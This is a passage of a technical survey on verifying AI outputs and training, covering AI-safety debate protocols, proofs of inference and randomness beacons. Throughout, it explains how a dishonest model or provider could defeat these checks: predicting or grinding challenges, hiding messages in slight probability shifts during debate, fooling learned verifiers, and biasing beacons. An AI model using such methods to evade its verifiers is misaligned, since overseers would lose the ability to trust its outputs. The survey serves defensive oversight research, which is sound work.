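The rest of the proof depends on robustness. If no question depends on earlier answers, a program is ε-robust when changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes its output. Otherwise, one changed answer can alter what the program asks next. For example, the program might ask whether a clause limits liability, and ask five more questions only if the answer is yes. In this case, an adversary changes some answers, the program reruns with true answers to any new questions, the adversary can change some of those answers, and so on. The program is ε-robust if its output stays the same for every input as long as the adversary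 changes at most a fraction ε of all the answers.

A simple score doesn't meet this definition. Suppose the program passes a contract if at least 95% of 10,000 answers are favorable. A contract that scores 94.9% would pass if ten unfavorable answers became favorable. But the proof uses robustness only for the contract under review, so the error bound should still hold for one that scores 90%. The developer could also raise the threshold to 96%. If at most 1% of the model's answers are wrong, any contract that meets the higher threshold has a true score of at least 95%.

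Chen and colleagues suggest making programs more robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if one bad clause should be enough to reject the contract, an adversary only has to flip the majority on that clause. To tolerate changes to 1% of all answers, the program would have to use about 2% of its questions on each such clause, so it could protect at most about 50 clauses.

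They also give two versions that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These replace the hash tree with an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads a few places in a long string and rejects if the string is far from every valid one. If no question depends on earlier answers, the contract and the judge determine the true list, so the model doesn't need to commit to its own. The verifier asks the judge about each opened answer and uses a second proof to check that each opened question really comes from the program. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the model first sends checksums that stop it from switching between similar lists. The verifier's challenges still have to arrive round by round. For an error of 2^−σ, the number of human judgements grows roughly as σ/ε times the number of levels of dependent questions.

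If the program consults a database instead of a person, and the database is encoded as a polynomial, the model commits to one polynomial for its queries and another for the answers. After the model gives a succinct argument about them, the verifier picks a random point, asks for the value of each polynomial at that point, and checks the answer with one database lookup. With a million queries, a database polynomial of degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, a wrong answer polynomial passes this test with probability about 2^−98. If the model knew the point before committing, it could choose a wrong answer polynomial that has the correct value at that point.

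### Why no single-model protocol covers every computation

A protocol that needed neither robustness nor a polynomial would be much more useful, but *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no such protocol can cover every computation that consults a random oracle. (An argument is *relativized* if it can deal with such computations, and ROM stands for random oracle model.) For any time limit t, a program that consults the oracle can solve some problem in about t steps, but no argument for that problem lets the verifier's number of oracle queries grow more slowly than t. This is true even of interactive arguments that are only computationally sound.

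The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a program that takes the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions and accepts if an even number are yes. When the number is odd, a cheating prover can reverse one answer and otherwise act as an honest prover would. If the reversed answer were correct, the claim would be true and the proof honest, so the proof normally passes. A verifier who asks 200 of the questions has only about a 2% chance of noticing the change.

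A second theorem covers claims that some hidden evidence exists. For some of these claims, the prover's messages cannot be much shorter than the evidence, even if the verifier can ask the oracle far more than t questions.

The theorems concern a random oracle, whose answers have no pattern, so they leave open whether a real lawyer's judgements, which have many patterns, can be checked. They show that a general method has to use some property of the judge or the program, such as robustness or algebraic structure. Barbara and colleagues point to earlier succinct arguments for computations that consult other kinds of oracle, including one whose answers follow a random low-degree polynomial.

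### Debate without coins

Another way around the limit is to add a second model. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI models to debate each other in front of a human judge. Their theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater does only slightly more work than the computation itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

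The simplest protocol assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A writes out every step of the computation, including the judge's answers. Debater B names a step that it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. In another version, A describes the state of the computation halfway through, B chooses the half that contains the error, and they repeat this until one step is left. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

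Neither version uses randomness, and the honest debater always wins. The protocol also handles the program that counts yeses, because B can point to a single wrong answer among 10,000. The model must not be able to predict which randomly chosen place a spot check will examine. In a debate, B chooses where to look after reading A's work, and any error gives an honest B a winning move, so even predicting B perfectly wouldn't help A.

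The protocol therefore depends on B instead of on randomness. It guarantees that A loses with a false claim if B plays honestly, whereas a certificate has to be sound without relying on an honest model. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, proper incentives for them to oppose each other, and at least one that tells the truth. This objection is serious when a developer uses two copies of the same model, because they might share a blind spot or an incentive to let an error pass.

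### Debate when judges disagree

Real judges vary, so the 2023 paper also treats each answer as a probability. Debate then needs random draws. For each step of the computation:

1. A states the probability that the next answer is yes.
2. A asks a separate copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
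3. The answer counts as yes if the result is no larger than the probability A stated.
4. B may stop the debate and dispute that probability. The verifier then polls human judges, and A loses if the poll differs too much from its statement.

If B never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate. For example, if the copies reply 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.25, which counts as a yes for a stated probability of 0.30.

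Both debaters see the result, but only after A has stated the probability. If one debater picks its number uniformly and the other picks without knowing it, the result is uniform, so one honest debater is enough. A dishonest debater that saw the other's number first could choose the result. Dwork and Naor faced the same problem when two parties had to agree on a random string. Language models are also poor at making up random numbers. A version of the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified with the proof assistant Lean takes its randomness from outside the debate, which is safer in practice.

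The proof tolerates small errors in A's probabilities because it assumes the program is *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if no judge's probability shifts by more than δ, the program's chance of accepting shifts by at most about K × δ. The condition covers errors made without knowledge of the draw. This suggests that a debater that knew the draw early could adjust its probabilities to change the outcome of close cases, and the bound would no longer apply.

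The loss would probably be greater when A also proposes the plan under debate. A bad plan may still succeed on up to a third of the possible draws. If A knew the draws in advance, it could look for a bad plan that succeeds on them, as a cheating prover looks for a favorable hash. The draws should therefore come after the plan and after each probability.

The theorem describes how the required work grows, and its constants are large. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but settling a dispute takes 192 × d² × log 100 judgements, where d is 150 × K. With K equal to 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million. The Lean version has different constants. The guaranteed probability that a debate gives the right verdict is only 3/5, so the developer has to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

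### What fresh draws don't control

Even with perfectly fresh draws, this protocol leaves A some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a debater that wants both to win and to tell the verifier something outside the question. In one example, a debater arguing about whether a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

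The debater shifts every probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the program accepts. The transcript's information about the message grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it levels off. For K equal to 1, the largest safe shift is about 1 in 2,400. With the published constants, conveying most of a one-bit message would then take several million steps, up to an unknown constant factor.

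Better randomness would protect only the verdict, so the remedy is a consistency check. Holland and colleagues propose letting B also object to a consistent drift over the last W steps. An honest A then still wins a true claim at least 60% of the time, while a debater that keeps shifting its probabilities by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. The verifier has to check more steps, and the new rule narrows A's freedom only if W is above 256. With W = 10,000, the rule catches shifts as small as 1 in 15,000.

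### Betting on probabilities

A debater that doesn't write out every step can exploit a different weakness by breaking an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither model can find the false one. For example, both models may be able to run a quick test showing that a huge number is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, and claims separately for each of several ranges that the number has no factor there. One of these claims must be false, but finding it would mean factoring the number. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

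Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the second model an easier job. It no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate starts with the prover's yes-or-no answer to the main question and the estimator's probability for a yes. A trusted source of randomness draws a yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then has four steps:

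1. The prover says whether the estimator's last probability was too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The trusted source draws one combination according to those probabilities.
4. The verifier works out whether the claim would be true for that combination. The prover gains if the result lies on the side it predicted and loses if it doesn't, and then chooses a subclaim for the next round.

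In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the draw.

In effect, the prover bets on each draw. The draws can be public afterwards, but the protocol steps imply that a prover who knew each draw before betting could win every round without knowing anything about the question. It could also match its first answer to the first draw, whether or not that answer was true. With three levels of subclaims and the reward settings for a stability parameter ρ of 4, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average total reward of at least 1/256. A single leaked draw in the second-to-last round, with the estimator at 50%, would be worth 1/8, which is 32 times as much.

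The parameter ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × δ of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

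Stability resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues assume, but wrongly assuming stability is safer. Their single-model protocol may accept a false claim if the program isn't robust. In prover–estimator debate, an honest prover with an unstable argument may lose, but a dishonest one gains nothing, because soundness doesn't depend on stability.

However, the theorem bounds the prover's average reward over many questions, not the chance that any particular false claim succeeds, so it is a guarantee about training incentives rather than certificates. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. One factor in the bound is q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about 1,500 for three subclaims but over 10 billion for ten.

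### A draw that has to stay secret

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) considers a verifier with a small, fixed amount of memory. A prover and a refuter argue about a computation on a machine with several reading heads, each at its own place in the input. The prover reports what every head reads, but the verifier can follow only one head. At the start of each round, the verifier secretly picks a head and checks the reports about it. The verifier never sends the debaters a message.

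If the machine has 2k heads and the prover misreports one, the verifier catches the lie with probability above 1/(4k). The refuter can see the lie and concede the round, so a lie the verifier misses can't keep it running forever. The next round starts with a new secret pick, and the verifier accepts only if every round passes. With four heads and a target error of 1%, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses, regardless of input length. Such debates exist for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

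In the single-model spot check, the random pick comes after the model commits. Here the verifier picks a head before the prover says anything in the round, so only secrecy protects the pick. The verifier can't wait, because it has to follow that head from the beginning and has no room to store the other heads' positions. Gezer's proof explicitly requires that the false report not depend on the pick. A prover that knew the pick could report that head truthfully and lie about the others. Using one secret pick for all rounds would also make the repetition useless, since a lie that passed once would pass every time. A hash of the transcript can't replace the secret random picks, because the prover could compute it too.

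### Models that learn to convince a checker

The verifier in the protocols above follows fixed rules. Researchers have also trained models to convince a checker, and the guarantee then depends on whether that checker is fixed or learned.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then prove the answer correct to a fixed verifier with a known soundness error. As Chen and colleagues explain, soundness is the standard kind, while completeness holds only on average over the questions. The model may fail to prove some right answers, but training can't raise its chance of convincing the verifier of a wrong one above the soundness error.

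Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of multipliers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. The equation implies that every common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 6, so none can be larger. This verifier uses no randomness, and its check remains sound even if the model knows the whole procedure. In a proof system with random challenges, the verifier would have to draw new ones at deployment, even if the model had trained on thousands of old ones.

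In a *prover–verifier game*, which Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse proposed in 2021, the verifier is a neural network too. In two small algorithmic tasks, their trained verifier remained reliable even after they froze it and optimised messages to fool it. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained small verifiers on school mathematics, together with helpful provers that wrote correct solutions and sneaky ones that wrote convincing wrong ones. These verifiers read the whole solution and issue no challenges, so there are none for a prover to know in advance. A dishonest prover would instead learn to fool the verifier from its weights or past verdicts.

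In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, a learned verifier exchanges several messages with one or more provers. Hammond and Adam-Day tested this exchange on a toy problem about networks and on checking computer code. If such a verifier chose its questions without randomness, anyone with a copy could predict them by running it. Random choices would make the questions harder to predict but would not by themselves create a soundness bound. Experiments with learned verifiers measure how often the tested provers fool them, and a new prover may succeed more often.

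### Audits of training runs

Random checks can also cover how a company trained its model, in which case the company is the prover. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they hold. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the company would have to show which training run produced the recorded weights.

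Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on this last step in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The company gives the verifier its training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier reruns some of the stretches of training between checkpoints and compares the results with the saved weights. If it picks the stretches at random, the odds are the same as in the contract spot check, so it will probably notice widespread cheating but can easily miss a single false stretch.

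The company has to commit to its data and checkpoints before it learns which stretches of the training run the verifier will rerun. Otherwise, as with the contract, it could fake all the others. The verifier must also allow for small differences, because different chips don't reproduce a training run exactly.

Training itself uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and the order of the data. A company that could choose these numbers freely might try many sets and keep the one that best suited its purpose. Choi and colleagues therefore include a way for the company to commit before training to its random seed, the short value that generates the numbers.

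The table compares the protocols. Its last column is inferred from the protocol steps, except for the secret-head debate, where Gezer states the requirement in the proof.

| Protocol | What is random, and when | Does the prover see it? | Effect of early knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model check with a human judge | 2/ε positions, after the root | Yes, after committing | False claims can always pass |
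| Version without a hash tree | Challenges in each round | Yes, round by round | The error bound no longer applies |
| Version for a polynomial database | One point, after both commitments | Yes, after committing | False claims can always pass |
| Debate with a consistent judge | Nothing | – | None |
| Debate with varying judges | One number per step, after A states a probability | Yes, after its statement | A can tip close cases, or choose a plan to suit the draws |
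| Prover–estimator debate | A yes or no at the start and sampled subclaims in each round, after the prover's bet | Yes, after betting | The prover can win its bets without knowing the answer |
| Debate with a secret head | One head per round, before the prover's reports | Never | False claims can always pass |
| Self-proving model | Depends on the proof system; nothing for common divisors | Depends on the proof system | None for common divisors |
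| Prover–verifier game in which the verifier only reads | No challenge | – | No proven bound to lose |
| Training audit | Stretches to rerun, after the company commits | Yes, after committing | Stretches that the verifier doesn't rerun can be false |

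## Which AI certificates already work without a live verifier?

Single-message certificates now exist for statistical analysis, for running a trained model and, at a smaller scale, for training one. Only the certificates for statistical algorithms that make no random choices keep their full guarantee without a hash function. Most of the others use the Fiat–Shamir transform.

### Certificates for statistical algorithms

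A *statistical query* is a request for the fraction of a population that has some property, such as the fraction of passages that mention liability and that the lawyer rejected. The answer may be off by up to a fixed tolerance τ. Many learning algorithms can work from such answers without seeing individual data points.

Ngo and Kim use this to let a developer publish a trained model with a certificate that other people can check against their own data. Suppose a developer trains a program to predict which passages a lawyer will reject, and a law firm wants to know whether it suits the firm's documents. If the training algorithm makes no random choices, the procedure has three steps:

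1. The developer runs the algorithm, answers each query from its own data to within τ/3, and publishes the predictor with a list of the queries and answers.
2. The firm reruns the algorithm, taking every answer from the list. It rejects if the algorithm asks something that isn't on the list or produces a different predictor.
3. The firm estimates all the answers from a sample of its own documents, also to within τ/3. It rejects if any estimate differs from the listed answer by more than 2τ/3.

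If the firm accepts, every listed answer is within τ of the truth for the firm's documents. The algorithm could therefore have produced the same predictor from those documents, so its guarantees about its results hold for the firm's documents too. This is true even if the developer lied or used quite different documents.

This soundness is statistical, because the procedure uses no cryptography. The only risk is that the firm's sample is unrepresentative. The sample serves as the random challenge, so the developer shouldn't see it before publishing the certificate. Otherwise, the developer could choose among the tolerated answers to steer the algorithm towards queries on which the sample is misleading.

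The firm knows all k queries before it draws its sample, so the amount of data it needs grows only with log k, while the developer's grows with roughly √k. Suppose the algorithm makes a million queries, τ is three percentage points, and the firm accepts a 1% risk of a misleading sample. A standard bound on averages then requires about 96,000 passages, compared with 50,000 for a hundred queries. For the developer, Ngo and Kim's formula gives about 92 million passages if its unspecified constant is 1. If a lawyer has to judge each of the firm's 96,000 passages, that still takes 1,600 hours at a minute each.

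The certificate is small. The firm's rerun regenerates the queries, so the developer can publish just the answers, which take about two megabytes for a million queries at two bytes each.

However, the firm saves data but not computing time, because it has to rerun the whole algorithm. Few users have the computing power to do that for a large neural network. Ngo and Kim also show that this framework offers no general shortcut. The *VC dimension* d of a class of predictors is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. To certify that a predictor is nearly the best in its class, a verifier needs a number of statistical queries that grows exponentially in √d, even with a live prover.

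A rejection is also hard to interpret. Ngo and Kim guarantee that an honest certificate will pass, but only if both parties' data come from the same distribution. If the firm's documents come from a different one, the firm may reject a predictor that would have worked well for it.

### Algorithms that make random choices

As in the training audits, if a learning algorithm makes random choices, the developer must not be free to pick them. In a live protocol, the verifier would supply them.

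Ngo and Kim divide such an algorithm into *epochs*. Each epoch starts with a fresh random string and involves no other random choices. (In machine learning, the word usually means one pass through the training data.) An algorithm that randomises only its starting point has one epoch. If it instead picks random examples at each of a million steps, it has a million epochs.

To do without a live verifier, the prover computes each epoch's string by hashing all its messages so far. The resulting certificate is only computationally sound, and the proof needs a random oracle. If the original algorithm fails with probability γ and has ℓ epochs, a prover that makes t hash queries succeeds with probability at most

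(t + ℓ choose ℓ) × γ,

which is about t^ℓ·γ/ℓ! when t is large. The loss is exponential in the number of epochs for the same reason as with rounds: the prover can retry in each one.

For γ = 2^−128 and 2^40 hash queries, the bound is 2^−88 with one epoch, 2^−49 with two and about 1 in 1,500 with three. With four epochs it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and an algorithm with a tiny chance of failing in each separate epoch could do much better. But γ still has to be tiny. If an algorithm fails in 1% of its runs, which may be good enough for an ordinary analysis, the bound is useless against a prover that computes a hundred hashes.

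The algorithm must also stay correct when the party answering its queries can see its random choices. For example, an algorithm might give each of 10,000 answers a random plus or minus sign and add them up, where each answer may be off by 0.01. If the answering party doesn't know the signs, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about 1. If it does know them, it can make all the errors add up, and the total is off by 100. A certificate's prover always knows the signs, because it computes them itself.

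Ngo and Kim call a party with this knowledge a *public-state oracle*, and their theorem covers only algorithms that work with such an oracle. An algorithm that depends on hidden choices needs a live exchange. The verifier runs the algorithm, sends the prover one query at a time, and checks all the answers at the end.

Reducing the number of epochs isn't always easy either. Expanding one seed into all the random numbers would leave a single epoch, but the prover would then see every later choice at the start. Ngo and Kim suggest looking for algorithms that provably work with weaker randomness.

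### A certificate for a reward model's score

The second design certifies how a provider computed a result. A *reward model* is a language model that scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. A developer that rents one from a provider can't tell whether the provider ran the agreed model or a cheaper one. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, attach a certificate to each score. (The name stands for "verifiable reward-model-as-a-service".)

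The provider first commits to the model's weights. For each request, it proves that running those weights on a given input, in a declared form of integer arithmetic, produces the score. This input is the table of numbers the model makes from the text in its first step. The proof doesn't cover that step, so the certificate alone doesn't show that the numbers came from the text the customer sent.

The prover splits the model's run into small tasks. It uses sumcheck to prove the matrix multiplications, additions and other arithmetic. For functions such as exponentials, it shows that each input-output pair appears in a published table, a method called a *lookup argument*. Further checks ensure that the output of one task is the input of the next, and that the weights in each task match the commitment.

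The challenges come from Poseidon2, a hash function designed to be cheap to compute inside proofs. Before each challenge, the hash covers the following items in a fixed order, with a tag to separate different kinds of data:

- the ordered list of tasks
- the commitments to the weights and the intermediate tables
- the prover's messages so far
- the identifiers of the request, the verifier program and the arithmetic settings

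The order also matters within each task. In a lookup, the prover commits to the values it looks up and to how often it uses each table entry before it computes the first challenge. It then commits to a second set of values that depend on this challenge, computes another challenge and starts the sumcheck. Likewise, it hashes the commitments to all the weights before it learns where it must open them.

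A valid proof can still mislead if it leaves out the request or the model. Liao and colleagues ran a generic proof of inference on two tiny models and then replaced details such as the request identifier and the model commitment. The generic verifier accepted six kinds of substitution because its claim didn't include those details. A reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all six.

### The stated bound and the costs

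Liao and colleagues bound the probability that a false score passes by the sum of three terms:

c·(m·ℓ·δ + B)/F + ε_bind + Q/2^κ.

The first term covers the algebraic checks. It grows with the number of tasks m, the number of variables ℓ and degree δ of the polynomials, and the batch size B, and it shrinks as the field size F grows. For the prototype, it is below 2^−220. The second term is the chance of breaking the commitments. The third term applies to a prover that makes Q queries to a hash function with κ-bit outputs, treated as a random oracle. With κ = 254 and Q = 2^80, it is 2^−174.

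The usual random oracle argument would also multiply the first term by Q, but that makes little difference here because 2^80 × 2^−220 is only 2^−140.

The commitments are the weakest part. VRMaaS uses KZG commitments on BN254, an elliptic curve over a 254-bit field, and the AI discoveries of late 2026 have cast doubt on the security of curves about this size. KZG commitments also depend on a secret number from their initial setup, and anyone who kept it could open a commitment falsely. Liao and colleagues warn that 2^−220 is not the security level of the whole system.

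On one A100 graphics card, producing a complete certificate took between 49.8 seconds (one billion parameters, 256 tokens of text) and 206.1 seconds (eight billion parameters, 512 tokens). Checking it took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds. In the 206-second case, proving the computation took 21 seconds and tying the weights to the commitment took 155. The prover can't reuse the work of tying the weights to the commitment, because the hash determines new places to open for every request.

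This overhead is more acceptable for later audits and payment disputes than for live use. VRMaaS can also produce a 164-byte proof for a blockchain, but that proof covers only some of the checks, so a contract that needs the full guarantee must also wait for an auditor's verdict.

### Proving the output of larger models

Two other systems prove inference (a run of a trained model) at a larger scale. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a committed model produced a particular reply, including every random choice of a word. The seed for those choices depends on a value from the customer, so the provider can't simply try seeds until it gets a reply it likes.

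Sable works in a field with about 2^31 elements, which makes the prover fast, but some sums inside a language model come close to the size of the field. If a sum exceeded it, an equation could hold for the remainders but not for the actual numbers, and a prover could change the computation without failing the check. Random challenges can't catch this kind of error, because the equation being tested is true in the field. Sable therefore also proves that each number stays within safe limits.

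Sable relies on hash functions and needs no elliptic curves. Solberg gives a round-by-round soundness error of 2^−103 in the random oracle model, including the effect of a puzzle that adds computation to each attempt. A prover that computed 2^64 hashes would therefore succeed with probability about 2^−39.

According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model and hides its weights. Under its default policy, one proof covers a single token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply. Anthropic proved the soundness of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but only tested the programs that implement it.

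| System | Proof system | Hash function | Largest model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRMaaS | Sumcheck, lookups and KZG commitments | Poseidon2 | 8 billion parameters | 206 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Sable | Sumcheck, lookups and a commitment built from hash trees | BLAKE3 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Interactive oracle proofs with error-correcting codes | BLAKE2b, in its hash trees | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 |

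The speeds aren't directly comparable because the hardware and the claims differ. All three systems prove computations by an integer version of the model, not the floating-point version that companies normally run. For one of Sable's models, the two versions had the same most likely next word only 86.3% of the time. A provider that wants exact proofs has to serve the integer version to its customers.

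In September 2026, *Beyond Training*, a survey of governance tools, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and estimated that they cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. Solberg's figures are already better than that estimate suggests. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But the proof is 134.8 megabytes, takes 19 seconds to check and isn't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable mainly suits models with public weights.

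### Fixed models and arbitrary programs

Each system in the table proves a fixed kind of model, whose structure the verifier knows. Other systems accept a wider range of models. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) compiles different models into proofs and combines many small proofs into one. It reports proving times up to six times shorter than a general-purpose system's. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) adapts Jolt, which proves that a virtual computer ran a program correctly, to follow a model's operations on whole tables of numbers instead of individual processor instructions. It reads models in ONNX, a common file format, and its largest benchmark is GPT-2, with 125 million parameters.

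The difference affects security as well as speed. The GKR failure required a circuit that could compute its own challenge, and a published, fixed model structure gives an untrusted prover much less freedom to build one.

### Proving only a sample of the work

Provers can save time by proving only a random part of the model's run, as in the contract spot check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a provider that runs its normal floating-point model, commits to a record of the run, and proves a sample of the steps. In the fully non-interactive version, a hash function picks 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups.

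Most of those samples are needed only because the prover can retry. If half of the work in a group is wrong, each sample misses the errors half the time, so 105 samples all miss them with probability 2^−105. Song allows for a prover that makes 2^64 attempts, which raises the probability to 2^−41 for the group. If the prover had only one attempt, 41 samples would give the same probability.

A second version takes its seed from outside and needs only 153 samples, but it accepts a larger error, 2^−20 instead of 2^−40, and allows for only 2^30 attempts. By the same arithmetic, an error of 2^−40 with 2^30 attempts would take about 213 samples, so less than two thirds of the apparent saving comes from the limit on attempts.

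At these settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song argues that the common ways to save money, such as switching to a cheaper model, corrupt much more than half of the computation. Lowering this limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers in models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters. Its commitments use the same elliptic curve as VRMaaS. In the reported timings, the prover derived the challenges from its own record of the run, with no outside source of randomness.

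### Proofs of training

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it takes far more computation, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves random choices. Early work by Garg and colleagues measured which parts took the most resources. A later system, Kaizen, combines the proofs of many training steps. With ZkAudit, a provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request further computations.

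*zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to make such proofs efficient enough for large language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers adjusting a small part of an existing model, which takes less compute. An accepted proof shows that the provider used only permitted data, kept to the declared settings, and did not skip or reorder any updates.

### A correct computation can give a wrong answer

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced an answer, but the answer may still be false or harmful, so a provider could attach a valid certificate to every mistake its model makes. In Liao and colleagues' tests on 256-token texts, the smallest reward model picked the better of two answers only 56% of the time, and the integer version did so 54.5% of the time.

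This limits how much such proofs help with an untrusted AI. They can stop a provider from secretly replacing one model with another. But if the agreed model itself approves a dangerous contract, the certificate shows only that the model approved it. A proof of training has the same limit, because a company can follow its declared procedure exactly and still produce a model that deceives people.

Ngo and Kim's certificates guarantee more about the result. If the firm accepts one, the predictor meets the algorithm's stated goal on the firm's own documents, no matter how the developer found the predictor. That goal is usually a low average error, so the predictor may still miss the most important clause.

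A proof of computation can establish that an answer is right only if the program it shows was run is a reliable test of the answer. For example, it could show that a trusted proof checker accepted a long mathematical proof, which would spare the reader from running the checker. Nobody has such a program for the quality of a contract, so the developer still needs the lawyer.

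## How can unpredictable challenges be restored or made unnecessary?

To keep the prover from computing its own challenges, a developer can draw each challenge after the prover commits or delay publishing the hash function's key. Unpredictable challenges are unnecessary if the prover supplies a formal proof that a program checks in full, or if several provers do the same work and the verifier checks only the places where they disagree.

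### Drawing the challenge from a public beacon

A live verifier, such as the lawyer who draws 200 positions after receiving the root, restores the full guarantee with one extra exchange. But later readers have to trust that the lawyer drew the positions fairly and at the right time. A *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes fresh random values on a fixed schedule, removes that need, because anyone can look up an old value and recompute the positions. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* suggests using one to assign court cases to judges or choose officials for financial audits.

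NIST set up a prototype randomness beacon in 2013. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the current design and was still a draft in January 2025. The beacon publishes a *pulse*, typically once a minute, that contains 512 fresh random bits, the time and a digital signature. Each pulse also includes a hash of the previous one, so the operator can't replace an old pulse without breaking the chain of hashes.

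Kelsey and colleagues advise users to fix everything about a draw in advance. Applied to the contract, their procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes a statement that contains the root, names the beacon and the exact pulse, and gives the number of positions to open. It also sets out what happens if the beacon misses that pulse.
2. Before the pulse appears, the developer publishes a hash of the statement and of the program that will pick the positions.
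3. Once the pulse is out, anyone can hash it together with the published hash and run the program on the result to get the positions.
4. The model opens those positions, and the lawyer judges the answers.

A pulse proves that anything computed from it came later, but not that the root came earlier. If the model could choose its root after the pulse, it could try one list after another, as with Fiat–Shamir. The root therefore needs its own dated public record. One candidate is Twine, a protocol that links the hash chains of different beacons. According to The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers*, the linked chains act as a timestamp.

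The record must also show only one root per claim, or the developer could publish many and later present one that passed. The developer could likewise choose a favorable pulse. At one pulse a minute, there are 1,440 a day, and about 14 of them would let a list with 1% errors pass a check of 460 positions. Kelsey and colleagues recommend the noon UTC pulse as a default for users who can't publish their plans beforehand.

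### Who could predict or bias a beacon?

NIST's beacon has a single operator. Its output is a hash of the whole pulse, including the signature, so corrupt software can't choose the output directly, but it can prepare many versions of a pulse and keep the one with the most useful output. Kelsey and colleagues give the example of hardware that makes about 2^20 signatures a minute. In one minute, the software could find a one-in-a-million output, and working a day ahead would let it control about ten more bits.

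A check of 2,400 answers about the contract has an error of about 2^−40. If the developer colluded with such an operator, the error would rise to about 2^−20, or 2^−10 with a day's preparation. Hardware that limits the rate of signatures would prevent most of this increase.

Predicting the challenges would do more damage. Corrupt software could produce its "random" values by encrypting a counter with a key that an outsider also has, and nobody without the key could tell. A model that learned this way which positions would be checked, before sending its root, could put every error elsewhere and always pass.

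Combining two beacons protects against one dishonest operator. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random value that the operator reveals in the next pulse, and the user hashes the revealed values from both beacons together. A dishonest operator can't change its value after seeing the other beacon's, but it can withhold that value, which forces the user to abandon the attempt. If the rules allow one new draw, a cheating prover's chance of passing roughly doubles.

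The randomness beacon drand divides trust among its members. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* lists these members, which include Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the Ethereum Foundation. Each member holds a share of one signing key. In every round, members sign the same message with their shares, and a threshold number of these partial signatures combine into a single signature that supplies the random value. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* explains that a group smaller than the threshold can neither predict nor bias this value.

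The threshold is more than half of the members. An attacker who controlled that many could compute every future value but couldn't change any, according to drand's *Security Model*. Giving the members new shares afterwards wouldn't help, because the sequence of values stays the same. An attacker with fewer shares could block enough honest members that its own signature was the last one needed. It would then see the value first and could delay its release. The deadline for the root should therefore fall well before the round.

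Drand's signatures use pairing-based cryptography, which the NSA advised operators in December to look for in their systems. A model that could compute discrete logarithms on drand's curve could recover the signing key and predict every round. NIST's values come from random number generators, so breaking its signatures would let an attacker forge pulses but not predict genuine ones.

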